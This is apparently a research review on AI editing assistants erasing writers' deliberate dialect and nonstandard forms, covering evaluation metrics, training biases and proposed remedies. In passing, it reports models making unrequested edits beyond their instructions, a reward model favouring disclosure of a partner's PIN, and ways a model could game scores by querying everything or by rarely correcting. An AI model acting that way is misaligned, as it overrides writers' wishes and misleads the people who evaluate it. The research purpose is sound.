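### Scoring the shop-sign passage

The passage about Mama and the shop sign shows how much an assistant's score depends on the reference. Suppose one assistant changes all six departures from standard English to the nearest standard form, and another changes only "new" to "knew". In the table, each departure counts as one edit. In the second reference, only "new" is an error, and the ambiguous "We was" is not scored.

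| Assistant | Reference | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes all six | All six are errors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fixes only "new" | All six are errors | 1 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| Changes all six | Only "new" is an error | 0.2 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Fixes only "new" | Only "new" is an error | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The assistant that ruined the joke looks twice as good as the one that kept it when their edits are compared with the first reference. Comparing the same edits with the second reference reverses the ranking.

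A good reference isn't enough if the formula gives over-correction too little weight. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CLEME2.0*, score four things separately. Hit is the share of errors fixed correctly, Wrong is the share changed to something incorrect, and Under is the share missed. Over is the share of the system's edits that changed text with no error. For a whole collection of texts, they combine them like this:

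Score = 0.45 × Hit + 0.35 × (1 − Wrong) + 0.15 × (1 − Under) + 0.05 × (1 − Over)

The assistant that changes everything has an Over score of 0.8 when scored against the second reference, because four of its five scored edits were unnecessary. Its total is still 0.96 out of 1, because over-correction can lower the total by at most 0.05.

Reporting Over alone helps, but the score depends on how many errors the text contains. If an assistant fixes 36 errors in a long memoir and also changes all four deliberate departures, Over is only 0.1, even though the assistant preserved none of those departures.

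### Two rates, and a measure of queries

A better approach is to calculate a separate rate for each kind of departure:

- Errors fixed = errors the assistant corrected ÷ all errors
- Departures kept = deliberate departures left as written ÷ all deliberate departures

It is better to report the share of errors corrected and the share of deliberate forms preserved separately than to combine them. An assistant that standardises everything would get a perfect score on the first and zero on the second, and an assistant that changes nothing would get the reverse. Averaging the two scores would give both assistants 0.5 and hide the difference between them. Choosing other weights would require deciding how much worse it is to remove a deliberate form than to miss an error, or vice versa, and people disagree about that.

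Neither rate covers doubtful departures such as "We was". A third measure could be the share of these that the assistant asks the writer about. To identify doubtful departures, researchers could show the text to several people other than the writer and select the ones where those people disagree about whether they were deliberate.

| Assistant | Errors fixed | Departures kept | Doubtful departures queried | Unneeded queries |
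|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes all six | 1 of 1 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| Changes nothing | 0 of 1 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| Fixes only "new" | 1 of 1 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| Queries all six | 0 of 1 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 5 |
| Fixes "new", queries "We was" | 1 of 1 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 0 |

In the table, a queried error counts as unfixed until the writer answers. Without the last column, an assistant could improve its score by asking about everything.

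These measures also leave out changes to text that was already standard. An assistant could fix "new", keep Mama's speech, and still turn "the money was gone" into "our funds were depleted". A full evaluation would count such changes too, for example as a number per 100 words.

### What automatic measures miss

An edit can score high on semantic similarity and still remove the writer's dialect. Navneet and colleagues asked five models to make texts more professional. Mistral-7B had the highest average similarity to the originals (0.86) but lost the most regional expressions, while Qwen3-8B had the lowest similarity (0.59) and lost the fewest. Qwen3-8B's low similarity suggests that it made many other changes, so counting regional expressions alone would also have been misleading.

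Stylometric distance measures how much a text's style differs from the writer's usual style. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this measure agrees with writers' own judgment. In the study, 81 people wrote some personal texts, such as wedding vows or apologies, without help. For other texts, they edited AI drafts until they sounded right. The correlation between the stylometric similarity scores and the writers' own ratings was only 0.244. On average, people felt the edited drafts represented their style as well as their unaided writing did, but the drafts scored as closer to AI text.

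The writers may have missed traces of the AI's style, or the program may have measured features they didn't care about. The program also compared different kinds of text, since nobody did the same task both ways. It did pick up some nonstandard habits. People's edits included apparent typos and unusual punctuation, which made the drafts more like their own writing. But a score for a whole text can't show whether a particular misspelling was accidental.

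Matching a rewrite to its source, as van Nuenen did, has the same limitation. If an assistant changed only the word "profeshunal", a program could easily match the two versions even though the joke would be gone.

Counting dialect features before and after an edit is more direct. Fleisig and colleagues wrote a guide to doing this by hand. For AAE, it includes habitual "be", the missing copula, "ain't" and verbs without the standard "-s", as in "He eat". A lower count after the edit shows that the assistant removed some dialect, but not whether the writer minded. The count could also stay the same if the assistant dropped one feature and added another, and it would include slips that look like dialect. Scores for how strongly a model prefers SAE endings are less direct still, because they involve no editing.

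Keeping a word or phrase may not preserve its effect. Navneet and colleagues describe "false preservation", such as when a model keeps "kindly" but the word no longer conveys respect for someone senior. They report that this became more common in one model when they asked it to preserve regional expressions, but they did not have speakers check this result.

### Model and human judges

A language model can compare the original and edited text and explain its verdict, but it detects small changes inconsistently. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) planted one change of meaning in each of 80 passages, such as "roughly 1.5 percent" becoming "exactly 1.5 percent". Four models then judged whether each passage had kept its meaning. In one condition, nothing else had changed, while in another, a model had reworded the rest of the passage but kept the altered sentence word for word.

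The judges wrongly approved the change much more often when the surrounding text was also reworded. The increase ranged from 23 percentage points for GLM 5.3 Flash to 60 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek rejected a change from "often" to "always" when it was the only edit, but approved it in the reworded passage, calling it "minor". This suggests that judges are least reliable for heavy rewrites, where writers can lose the most intended language.

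Giving judges a checklist of things to compare, including certainty, frequency and negation, cut wrong approvals by 24 to 76 points. The checklist may also make judges too strict, since GLM rejected about 10% of harmless changes to a heading when using it. To cover deliberate nonstandard language, the checklist would also need to include dialect, quotation and irony, which Kaliutau didn't test.

Dialect prejudice is a further problem. A judge would usually see AAE next to its SAE version, and Kondapally and Smerdon found models more biased when the two were shown together. Naming the dialects in the prompt made the bias worse, so telling a judge that the original is in AAE might not help. However, the models were rating traits such as intelligence, and they might behave differently when judging edits.

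Human judges can't always recover a writer's intent either. *iSarcasm* (2019) collected 4,484 tweets that their authors had labelled as sarcastic or not. When other people labelled the same tweets, their labels scored only 0.616 out of 1 against the authors', on a measure that combines precision and recall. Agreement among judges doesn't solve this, because several readers can make the same wrong guess. A panel of dialect speakers would be better at judging whether "He be working late" is natural AAE, but only the writer can say whether it belongs in a particular letter.

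### A sound test set

The labels should therefore come from the writers. For each departure, researchers could show the writer both forms and ask which one belongs in the text, without calling either a correction. Writers with no preference could say so, and those departures would count towards neither rate. Researchers could also vary the wording of the question to check whether it biases writers towards the standard form.

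*Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (2024) shows one way to collect outsiders' labels as well. People wrote replies to everyday situations and rated how sarcastic they had meant to be, and then several others rated the same replies. For departures from standard language, the writers' labels would serve as the right answers, and the outsiders' disagreements would identify the doubtful cases.

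A test should include the same nonstandard form both as an error and as a deliberate choice. For example, "new" for "knew" might be a slip in one text and intentional in another. An assistant that always corrected it would get one right and one wrong, so it couldn't do well by memorising a list of forms. Such pairs will be hard to find, and although asking people to plant mistakes would be easier, planted mistakes may not resemble real slips.

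The test should also use dialect that speakers actually wrote, like the tweets that Wu and colleagues started with, although a test of editing needs longer texts too. Native linguists who checked rule-generated dialect for *DialectLLM* (2026) found it too extreme or wrongly applied. An assistant might be right to correct a sentence that no speaker would write.

The set should cover several varieties of English and several requests, such as "proofread this", "fix the spelling" and "make this formal". Writers would have to label their nonstandard language separately for each request, because someone who wants to keep "We was" when asking for proofreading might want it changed when asking for formal text. Whole documents are better than single sentences because they give the assistant more evidence of what the writer meant. Karpo and Chernodub also found that models made fewer edits when they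 received several sentences at once, so testing one sentence at a time could exaggerate how much models over-correct.

A test set would need a few hundred deliberate departures from standard usage for each language variety. If an assistant keeps 90 out of 100 departures, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way. With 400 departures and the same rate, it is about three. Departures by the same person tend to be alike, so the set would also need many writers.

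### The closest existing collections

No existing benchmark appears to meet all these conditions, so there are no results to report for the two rates. Several collections meet some of the conditions.

*Lost in the Request* (2026) tests whether email assistants carry out requests. It separates learner-like slips from features of Indian, Singaporean, Black South African and Nigerian English, but a model wrote the slips and a program generated the dialect features. For *Misspelling Semantics In Thai* (2022), annotators labelled 1,484 misspellings as intentional or unintentional, but they had to guess what the writers meant. The study also measures how much the label varies for the same misspelling.

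| Collection | Who or what decides what counts | Errors and choices | Real dialect text | Tests editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navneet and colleagues | A list of 108 regional expressions | Choices only | Yes | Yes |
| *Lost in the Request* | The researchers' instructions and rules | Both | No | No |
| *Misspelling Semantics In Thai* | Annotators | Both | No | No |
| *iSarcasm* | The authors | Sarcasm only | No | No |
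| Zhan and colleagues | Experts and existing references | Errors only | No | Yes |

Navneet and colleagues' collection comes closest to measuring whether assistants preserve intended language. It includes real text in three regional varieties and three different requests. But it counts every listed expression as something to keep, so an assistant that returned each text unchanged would get a perfect score.

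The essays that Abdulhai and colleagues used offer another kind of evidence because the students revised their own drafts. If a departure from standard usage remains after revision, the writer may have wanted it or may have missed it. To help distinguish these cases, researchers could ask the writers about the remaining departures, which would take much less time than labelling every departure in the first draft.

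## How can models be trained to preserve intended language?

Researchers have trained models to make fewer unnecessary changes when correcting grammar and editing code. No one seems to have published an attempt to teach a model to distinguish deliberate departures from standard language from errors, which would require examples labelled by the writers themselves. Ordinary training also biases models against these departures, because the text they learn from contains little dialect, the usual grammar exercises treat nonstandard forms as errors, and the reward models that developers use to improve answers tend to score standard English higher.

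### How little dialect models read

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text, most of it from the web. Developers filter this text to remove junk. Some filters apply simple rules about length, repetition and symbols. Others, as *AboutMe* (2024) explains, score each page by how closely it resembles a reference collection that developers consider high quality. A page in dialect can therefore score badly just because the reference collection contains little dialect.

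Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 open collections for African American English (AAE), using a program that estimates how likely a text is to be in AAE. The program labelled between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents as AAE in most collections, and a smaller share in one limited to educational pages. The true figures may be lower, because three AAE speakers who checked a sample of the labelled documents found recognisable AAE features in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names.

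Filtering accounts for part of the shortage. C4, a widely used collection of web pages, leaves out any page containing a word on a block list. *Data Caricatures* found that this list removes about 37% of the documents labelled as AAE but only about 8% of all documents. The paper also tested 16 newer filters, and 13 were more likely to remove AAE than standard text. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good writing, so a preference for formal prose can't be the whole explanation.

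A scarcity of dialect in the training data cannot fully explain why assistants standardise it, since models can often recognise African American English and imitate it when asked. Later stages of training probably matter too.

### What grammar exercises teach

Researchers usually train a grammar corrector on sentences written by learners of English, each paired with an expert's corrected version. Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz (2025), in *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*, used two common collections in which 65% and 69% of the sentences contain errors. The remaining sentences are already standard, so the expert leaves them unchanged.

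A model trained on such pairs learns to change nonstandard sentences and keep standard ones. This training doesn't teach it that a nonstandard sentence can be right as written. When an expert leaves nonstandard language unchanged in these collections, it is usually an error the expert missed. Staruch and colleagues estimate that experts miss errors in at least 5 to 6% of sentences.

The researchers found these missed errors by accident when they asked Llama 3.1 70B to fix the spacing in the corrected sentences and change nothing else. Against these instructions, the model also changed the wording in 6 to 8% of the sentences. The researchers checked samples of these changes and judged 72 to 81% of them to be necessary corrections.

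### What reward models prefer

Developers then train assistants on people's preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which one they will choose. Developers use the reward model's scores to train the assistant, which can pick up any bias in them.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested 17 reward models for bias against AAE. The study took 1,843 prompts from a standard benchmark, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and used rules to translate the prompts and answers into AAE. A fair reward model should still score the preferred answer higher. On the original texts, the models did so about 78% of the time on average. Accuracy fell for all 17 models on the AAE versions, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

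Some of the new mistakes were serious. One reward model correctly favoured a refusal when a user asked "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but it favoured an answer that gave a PIN when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

Mire and colleagues also tested whether reward models give higher scores to replies in the user's own dialect. All 17 models scored Standard American English (SAE) replies higher, even when the prompt was in AAE. The average preference for SAE was almost as large after AAE prompts (Cohen's d = 0.57) as after SAE prompts (0.62). An assistant trained on these scores would learn to steer conversations towards SAE.

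However, these tests used AAE generated by rules, and AAE speakers had rated the output of one set of those rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. Awkward sentences, as well as dialect, may therefore have lowered the reward models' scores. Results on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly tweets, support this possibility. Nine of the reward models scored the AAE version higher, six scored the SAE version higher, and two showed no clear difference. But those texts had no prompts, and reward models aren't designed to score text without one.

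The study also scored replies rather than edits. A reward model that prefers "He is working late" in a reply might also prefer it in a proofread memoir, which would teach the assistant to standardise Mama's speech. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens.

### Three remedies for over-correction

Researchers have worked more on a related problem, the tendency of language models to over-correct when asked to fix grammar. One recent method addresses it during training, another after the model has edited the text, and a third while the model is choosing its answer.

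Staruch and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B first on sentences with errors, then on correct sentences only. The second stage used a lower learning rate, so each example changed the model less. This order was meant to teach the model to correct errors before teaching it when to leave text alone. In a separate experiment, they added each corrected sentence as an extra example that needed no changes, which also made the model less likely to edit.

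Park, Do and Lee (2025), in *Leveraging What's Overfixed*, let one model over-correct and then used a second to remove the unnecessary edits. They told GPT-3.5 to find as many errors as it could. A much smaller model, T5, then received both the original sentence and GPT-3.5's version and wrote the final one. They trained T5 towards two targets for each sentence. The first was the expert's correction, and the second was the original sentence with only those GPT-3.5 edits that the expert had also made. Adding this second target raised precision from 73.9% to 78.0%. Larger chat models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, did badly at the second step because they made further unnecessary changes.

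The method that Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, propose needs no training. The model corrects the same sentence eight times, with some randomness, and a program counts how many versions contain each edit. It applies an edit only if

count(edit) ≥ τ

where τ (tau) is a threshold from 1 to 8. In one example, a learner had written "when the semester start". Llama 3.1's single answer fixed the verb, but it also turned "can not" into "can't", replaced the British spelling "travelling" with "traveling" and added some irrelevant text. With a threshold of seven, only the corrected verb remained.

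All three studies used BEA-2019, a standard test consisting mostly of learners' writing.

| System | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, told to find every error | 51.9% | 69.4% | 54.6 |
| GPT-3.5, then T5 to reverse bad edits | 78.0% | 67.8% | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, single answer | 54.8% | 62.9% | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, vote over eight answers | 73.8% | 53.7% | 68.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, errors first and then correct sentences | 79.9% | 68.9% | 77.4 |

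Both methods that have a baseline in the table greatly increased precision, but the systems use different models, so the table can't show which method is best. Reversing bad edits lowered recall only slightly, while voting lowered Qwen3-8B's recall by about nine points. Voting also didn't help consistently on texts with many errors, such as a collection of German learners' writing, because it discarded too many good corrections.

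These scores measure agreement with an expert who corrected learners, so a higher score doesn't mean a system would keep dialect. Voting removes edits that vary from one attempt to the next, but a model biased toward SAE could change "We was" to "We were" all eight times. Training on correct sentences might not protect "We was" either, since those sentences are in standard English. T5 would restore "We was" only if the expert had left it unchanged.

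Reversing bad edits seems the easiest of the three to adapt. If writers, rather than an expert, supplied the targets, T5 could learn to restore the forms they wanted to keep.

### Prompting or fine-tuning?

A user can ask a model for minimal corrections, but a developer can also fine-tune it, or train it further on examples, to make minimal corrections by default. A 2026 study by Sumner and Dillon compared the two approaches on 1,000 short English essays by Korean writers. According to *When Less is More*, a blog post from CASS, Lancaster University's corpus linguistics centre, GPT-4o kept over-correcting even when told to fix only clear errors and not to swap words for synonyms. Fine-tuning worked much better, and about 500 good examples gave most of the benefit.

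The post gives no scores, so the size of the advantage is unclear. But if a few hundred examples are enough, a small team could collect them directly from writers. A model may need more examples to learn which departures from standard usage to keep, because making fewer changes is one general habit, whereas whether to correct "We was" depends on the text and the writer.

The post's main argument for minimal corrections is educational. If a learner writes "I enjoy to watch movies" and gets back a polished sentence, the mistake is hard to pick out from the other changes. A model trained to make small corrections would help these learners as well as people who want to keep their own style.

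### What happened with code

The most detailed experiment on training models to edit less comes from programming. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) examines models that fix a bug but rewrite much of the surrounding program. In one case, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60 when changing one line would have been enough.

The researchers took 400 short, working programs and inserted one or two small bugs into each. They therefore knew the smallest fix, which was to undo what they had done. They measured excess editing as

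e = d(model's version, buggy version) − d(smallest fix, buggy version)

where d is the share of the program's words and symbols that differ. A value of zero means the model changed no more than necessary.

Asking models to "keep as much of the original code as possible" cut average excess editing by about a third, from 0.195 to 0.131. Van Nuenen and, separately, Navneet and colleagues got reductions of about the same size with similar instructions about prose, although the three studies measured different things. The coding instruction also raised the share of bugs fixed by 2.3 percentage points. In grammar correction, by contrast, Karpo and Chernodub found that asking for minimal edits made models miss more errors.

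Zhu and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, in four ways and tested it on kinds of bugs left out of that training.

| Training method | Bugs fixed | Excess editing in successful fixes | Change in general coding score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the smallest fixes | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 |
| Imitating its own smallest successful fixes | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 |
| Learning to prefer smaller fixes to larger ones | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 |
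| Reinforcement learning | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 |

The model that imitated the smallest fixes solved 93% of problems with familiar bugs but fewer than half of those with new ones, so it seems to have memorised particular repairs. Reinforcement learning gave the best overall result. In this method, the model tries many fixes and learns from a score for each:

reward = 0.1 − e if the program passes its tests, and −0.2 if it fails

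A working fix with e above 0.3 scores worse than a broken one. Rewarding the model only for passing the tests left excess editing at 0.189, so the penalty for unnecessary changes was what made the edits small. The smaller edits carried over to real bugs in Java, a language the training hadn't included. Excess editing there fell from 0.114 to 0.060, while the share of bugs fixed stayed at about 7%.

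It is uncertain whether this would work as well for prose. Tests can show whether a program works, and in this case the researchers also knew the smallest fix. No test can show whether "We was" is the narrator's voice or a mistake, and the smallest correction depends on what the writer wanted.

The size of an edit is also a poor guide to the harm it does. The passage about Mama and the shop sign has 33 words. If an assistant fixed "new" but also changed "profeshunal" to "professional", that one unnecessary change would make e about 0.03. The reward would fall only from 0.10 to 0.07, although the assistant had ruined the joke. Swapping "gone" for "spent" would lower the reward by the same amount. In code, by contrast, when three experienced programmers compared pairs of fixes and had a preference, they nearly always considered the fix with less excess editing more faithful to the original.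 Prose would need a penalty that depends on which words the assistant changes.

### A proposed training recipe

These results suggest a way to train an assistant to keep what the writer intended, though nobody appears to have tested it.

Training examples, like test examples, should come in pairs in which the same form is an error in one text and deliberate in the other. The writers would again supply the labels, but different people should write the training and test texts.

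Developers could start by fine-tuning the model on a few hundred of these examples and then use reinforcement learning. The reward could use the same costs and benefits as the rule for when to keep, query or correct a departure, with one addition:

reward = B × errors fixed − C × deliberate departures changed − f × queries − g × unrequested changes

B is the benefit of fixing an error, C is the penalty for changing a deliberate departure from standard language, and f is the penalty for a query. The new term, g, is the penalty for changing standard text that the request didn't cover. When the model asks about a departure during training, a program can answer from the writer's labels.

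The next table applies this to the shop-sign passage, with B = 1, C = 4, f = 0.1 and g = 0.5. It assumes two training texts, one whose writer wants to keep "We was" and one whose writer wants it fixed. The model can't tell from either text whether "We was" is deliberate.

| What the assistant does | Reward if "We was" is deliberate | Reward if "We was" is an error | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
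| Fixes "new" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fixes "new" and queries "We was" | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Fixes "new" and changes "We was" | −3 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Fixes "new" and rewords "the money was gone" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Changes all six departures | −19 | −14 | −16.5 |

Asking about "We was" earns the highest average reward only because the training includes both a text where the phrase is deliberate and one where it is an error. If it were always deliberate, the model would earn slightly more by keeping it without asking, and if it were always an error, by correcting it without asking. When the surrounding text gives a clue, the model can earn more by using the clue than by asking, so it would also learn to ask only in doubtful cases.

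Someone still has to choose the values of B and C, but the formula would make that choice explicit, whereas in an ordinary reward model it is implicit in thousands of people's preferences.

Once the assistant is in use, developers could add edits that users undo to the training set, along with similar texts in which the writer looked at the correction and kept it.

### Learning intent from conversations

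An assistant might also learn what people want from its earlier conversations with them. *Edit Recommendation* (Kikuta, 2026) tested a version of this idea on real ChatGPT conversations. In each of 1,136 test cases, the assistant had just produced something, such as a program, an email or a translation, and the user was about to ask for a change. Eight models read the conversation up to that point and made five guesses about the request. Another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, judged whether any of the guesses covered everything the user went on to ask for.

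The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, succeeded in 47% of cases. Always offering the same five popular requests, such as making the text shorter, succeeded in 17%, so the conversations did contain useful evidence. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 57% of cases when the request contained nothing new, but in only 18% when the user added new information. For example, one user wanted an email to mention that a training session could be held during the team's Monday meeting, and the meeting hadn't come up earlier in the conversation.

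A writer's reasons for using a nonstandard form are often new information in this sense. If someone pastes in the shop-sign passage and writes "proofread this", the assistant can't tell from the conversation whether the narrator shares Mama's dialect. It has a better chance of knowing if the writer restored "ain't" in an earlier chapter. Conversations can therefore help an assistant remember preferences a writer has shown, but they help much less with preferences the writer hasn't yet expressed.

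Kikuta also trained a small model to predict when the guesses were likely to be right, so that the assistant could stay silent otherwise. With a strict setting, it showed GPT-6.1 Sol's suggestions in 28% of cases. They were right in 62% of those cases, but the user would have missed 63% of all the correct suggestions. A writing assistant could use the same method to decide when to ask about nonstandard wording, but it would also have to trade off bothering the writer against failing to ask when it should.

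The study is only indirect evidence about proofreading, because users were asking the assistant to change its own work, most often code, rather than deciding which of their own words to keep. The study also excluded conversations a filter had marked as toxic. Mire and colleagues cite earlier research that found such filters are more likely to label AAE tweets as offensive, so the remaining conversations may contain less dialect than people use.

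### Models that stop correcting

A model can preserve deliberate nonstandard language by changing hardly anything. Staruch and colleagues nearly produced such a model when they varied the learning rate for the final stage of training, which used only correct sentences.

| Learning rate in the final stage | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 65.1% | 58.3% | 63.6 |
| 0.0000003 | 73.5% | 50.1% | 67.2 |
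| 0.0000004 | 76.7% | 43.5% | 66.6 |
| 0.0000005 | 78.9% | 31.8% | 60.9 |

Between the second row and the last, precision rose by about five points, but recall fell by 18. A fairly small change in one setting made the model more cautious, mainly by causing it to miss more errors.

The proposed reward gives a model that changes nothing a score of zero, so a model can still score higher by fixing errors. But with C four times as large as B, a model that is bad at telling errors from deliberate choices would score highest by rarely correcting anything. Developers could detect this by reporting the share of errors fixed separately from the share of deliberate departures kept.

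### Exaggerated dialect

An assistant could also make the opposite mistake and add dialect. Developers might try to correct the imbalance in training by collecting more AAE from the web, but much of what they found would be poor imitation. In a study of training text by Deas and colleagues, AAE speakers judged that 51% of the C4 texts in which they recognised features of AAE were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of those didn't seem to have been written by a person. Others were company advertisements or forum posts such as "Dat be that real deal Hip Hop!", which often exaggerated the dialect. A model that learned from such texts might turn Mama into a caricature.

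A badly designed reward could have the same effect. If developers rewarded the assistant for the number of dialect features in the edited text, it could score higher by adding "ain't" to sentences the writer had left in SAE. The proposed reward avoids this by comparing the edit with the writer's words, so an added "ain't" counts as an unrequested change. Activation steering, which pushes a model towards AAE as it writes, would need a similar check before anyone used it for editing.

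### Changes that nobody read

Learning from users' reactions works only if the users have read the changes. Suppose an assistant wrongly changes one deliberate nonstandard phrase for each of 100 writers, and 70 of them accept everything without looking. Even if the other 30 all restore their own words, the records will contain 70 acceptances and 30 rejections. Training on those records as if every acceptance meant approval would lead the next version to make more of these changes, and the writers who don't read them would accept those too.

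Developers could count an acceptance only when the writer dealt with that change individually, rather than accepting every change at once. They could also ask a small sample of writers about particular changes to estimate how often acceptance means approval. But an assistant that learned only from people who restore their original words might serve confident writers well and learn little about people who feel ashamed of their dialect.

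### What a personal profile reveals

An assistant could avoid many mistakes by remembering each writer's choices. But that record might allow someone to infer the writer's background, and the texts used to build it may include private letters, job applications and memoirs. *Data Caricatures* and *Rejected Dialects* warn that collecting more AAE or building models that understand it better could expose its speakers to new privacy risks, including surveillance.

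Removing private details from training data takes a lot of work. For the edit-request study, Kikuta used only conversations in which the dataset's filter had found no personal information. He then searched them for passwords and other secrets and checked every result by hand.

It would be safer for an assistant to send the developer only the form that the writer restored, such as "We was" in place of "We were", without the surrounding text. But a model needs that text to learn why the writer kept the form. Google's keyboard avoids sending the text by training on the phone, but this is harder for a chat assistant that is too large to run there.

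An assistant can store one writer's choices without using them to train a model for everyone. It could keep a short list of the nonstandard forms to preserve in each document, show the list to the writer and delete it on request. Using the writer's text for training should require separate permission, because someone who wants an assistant to leave "We was" alone in a memoir hasn't agreed to let a company train a model on it.
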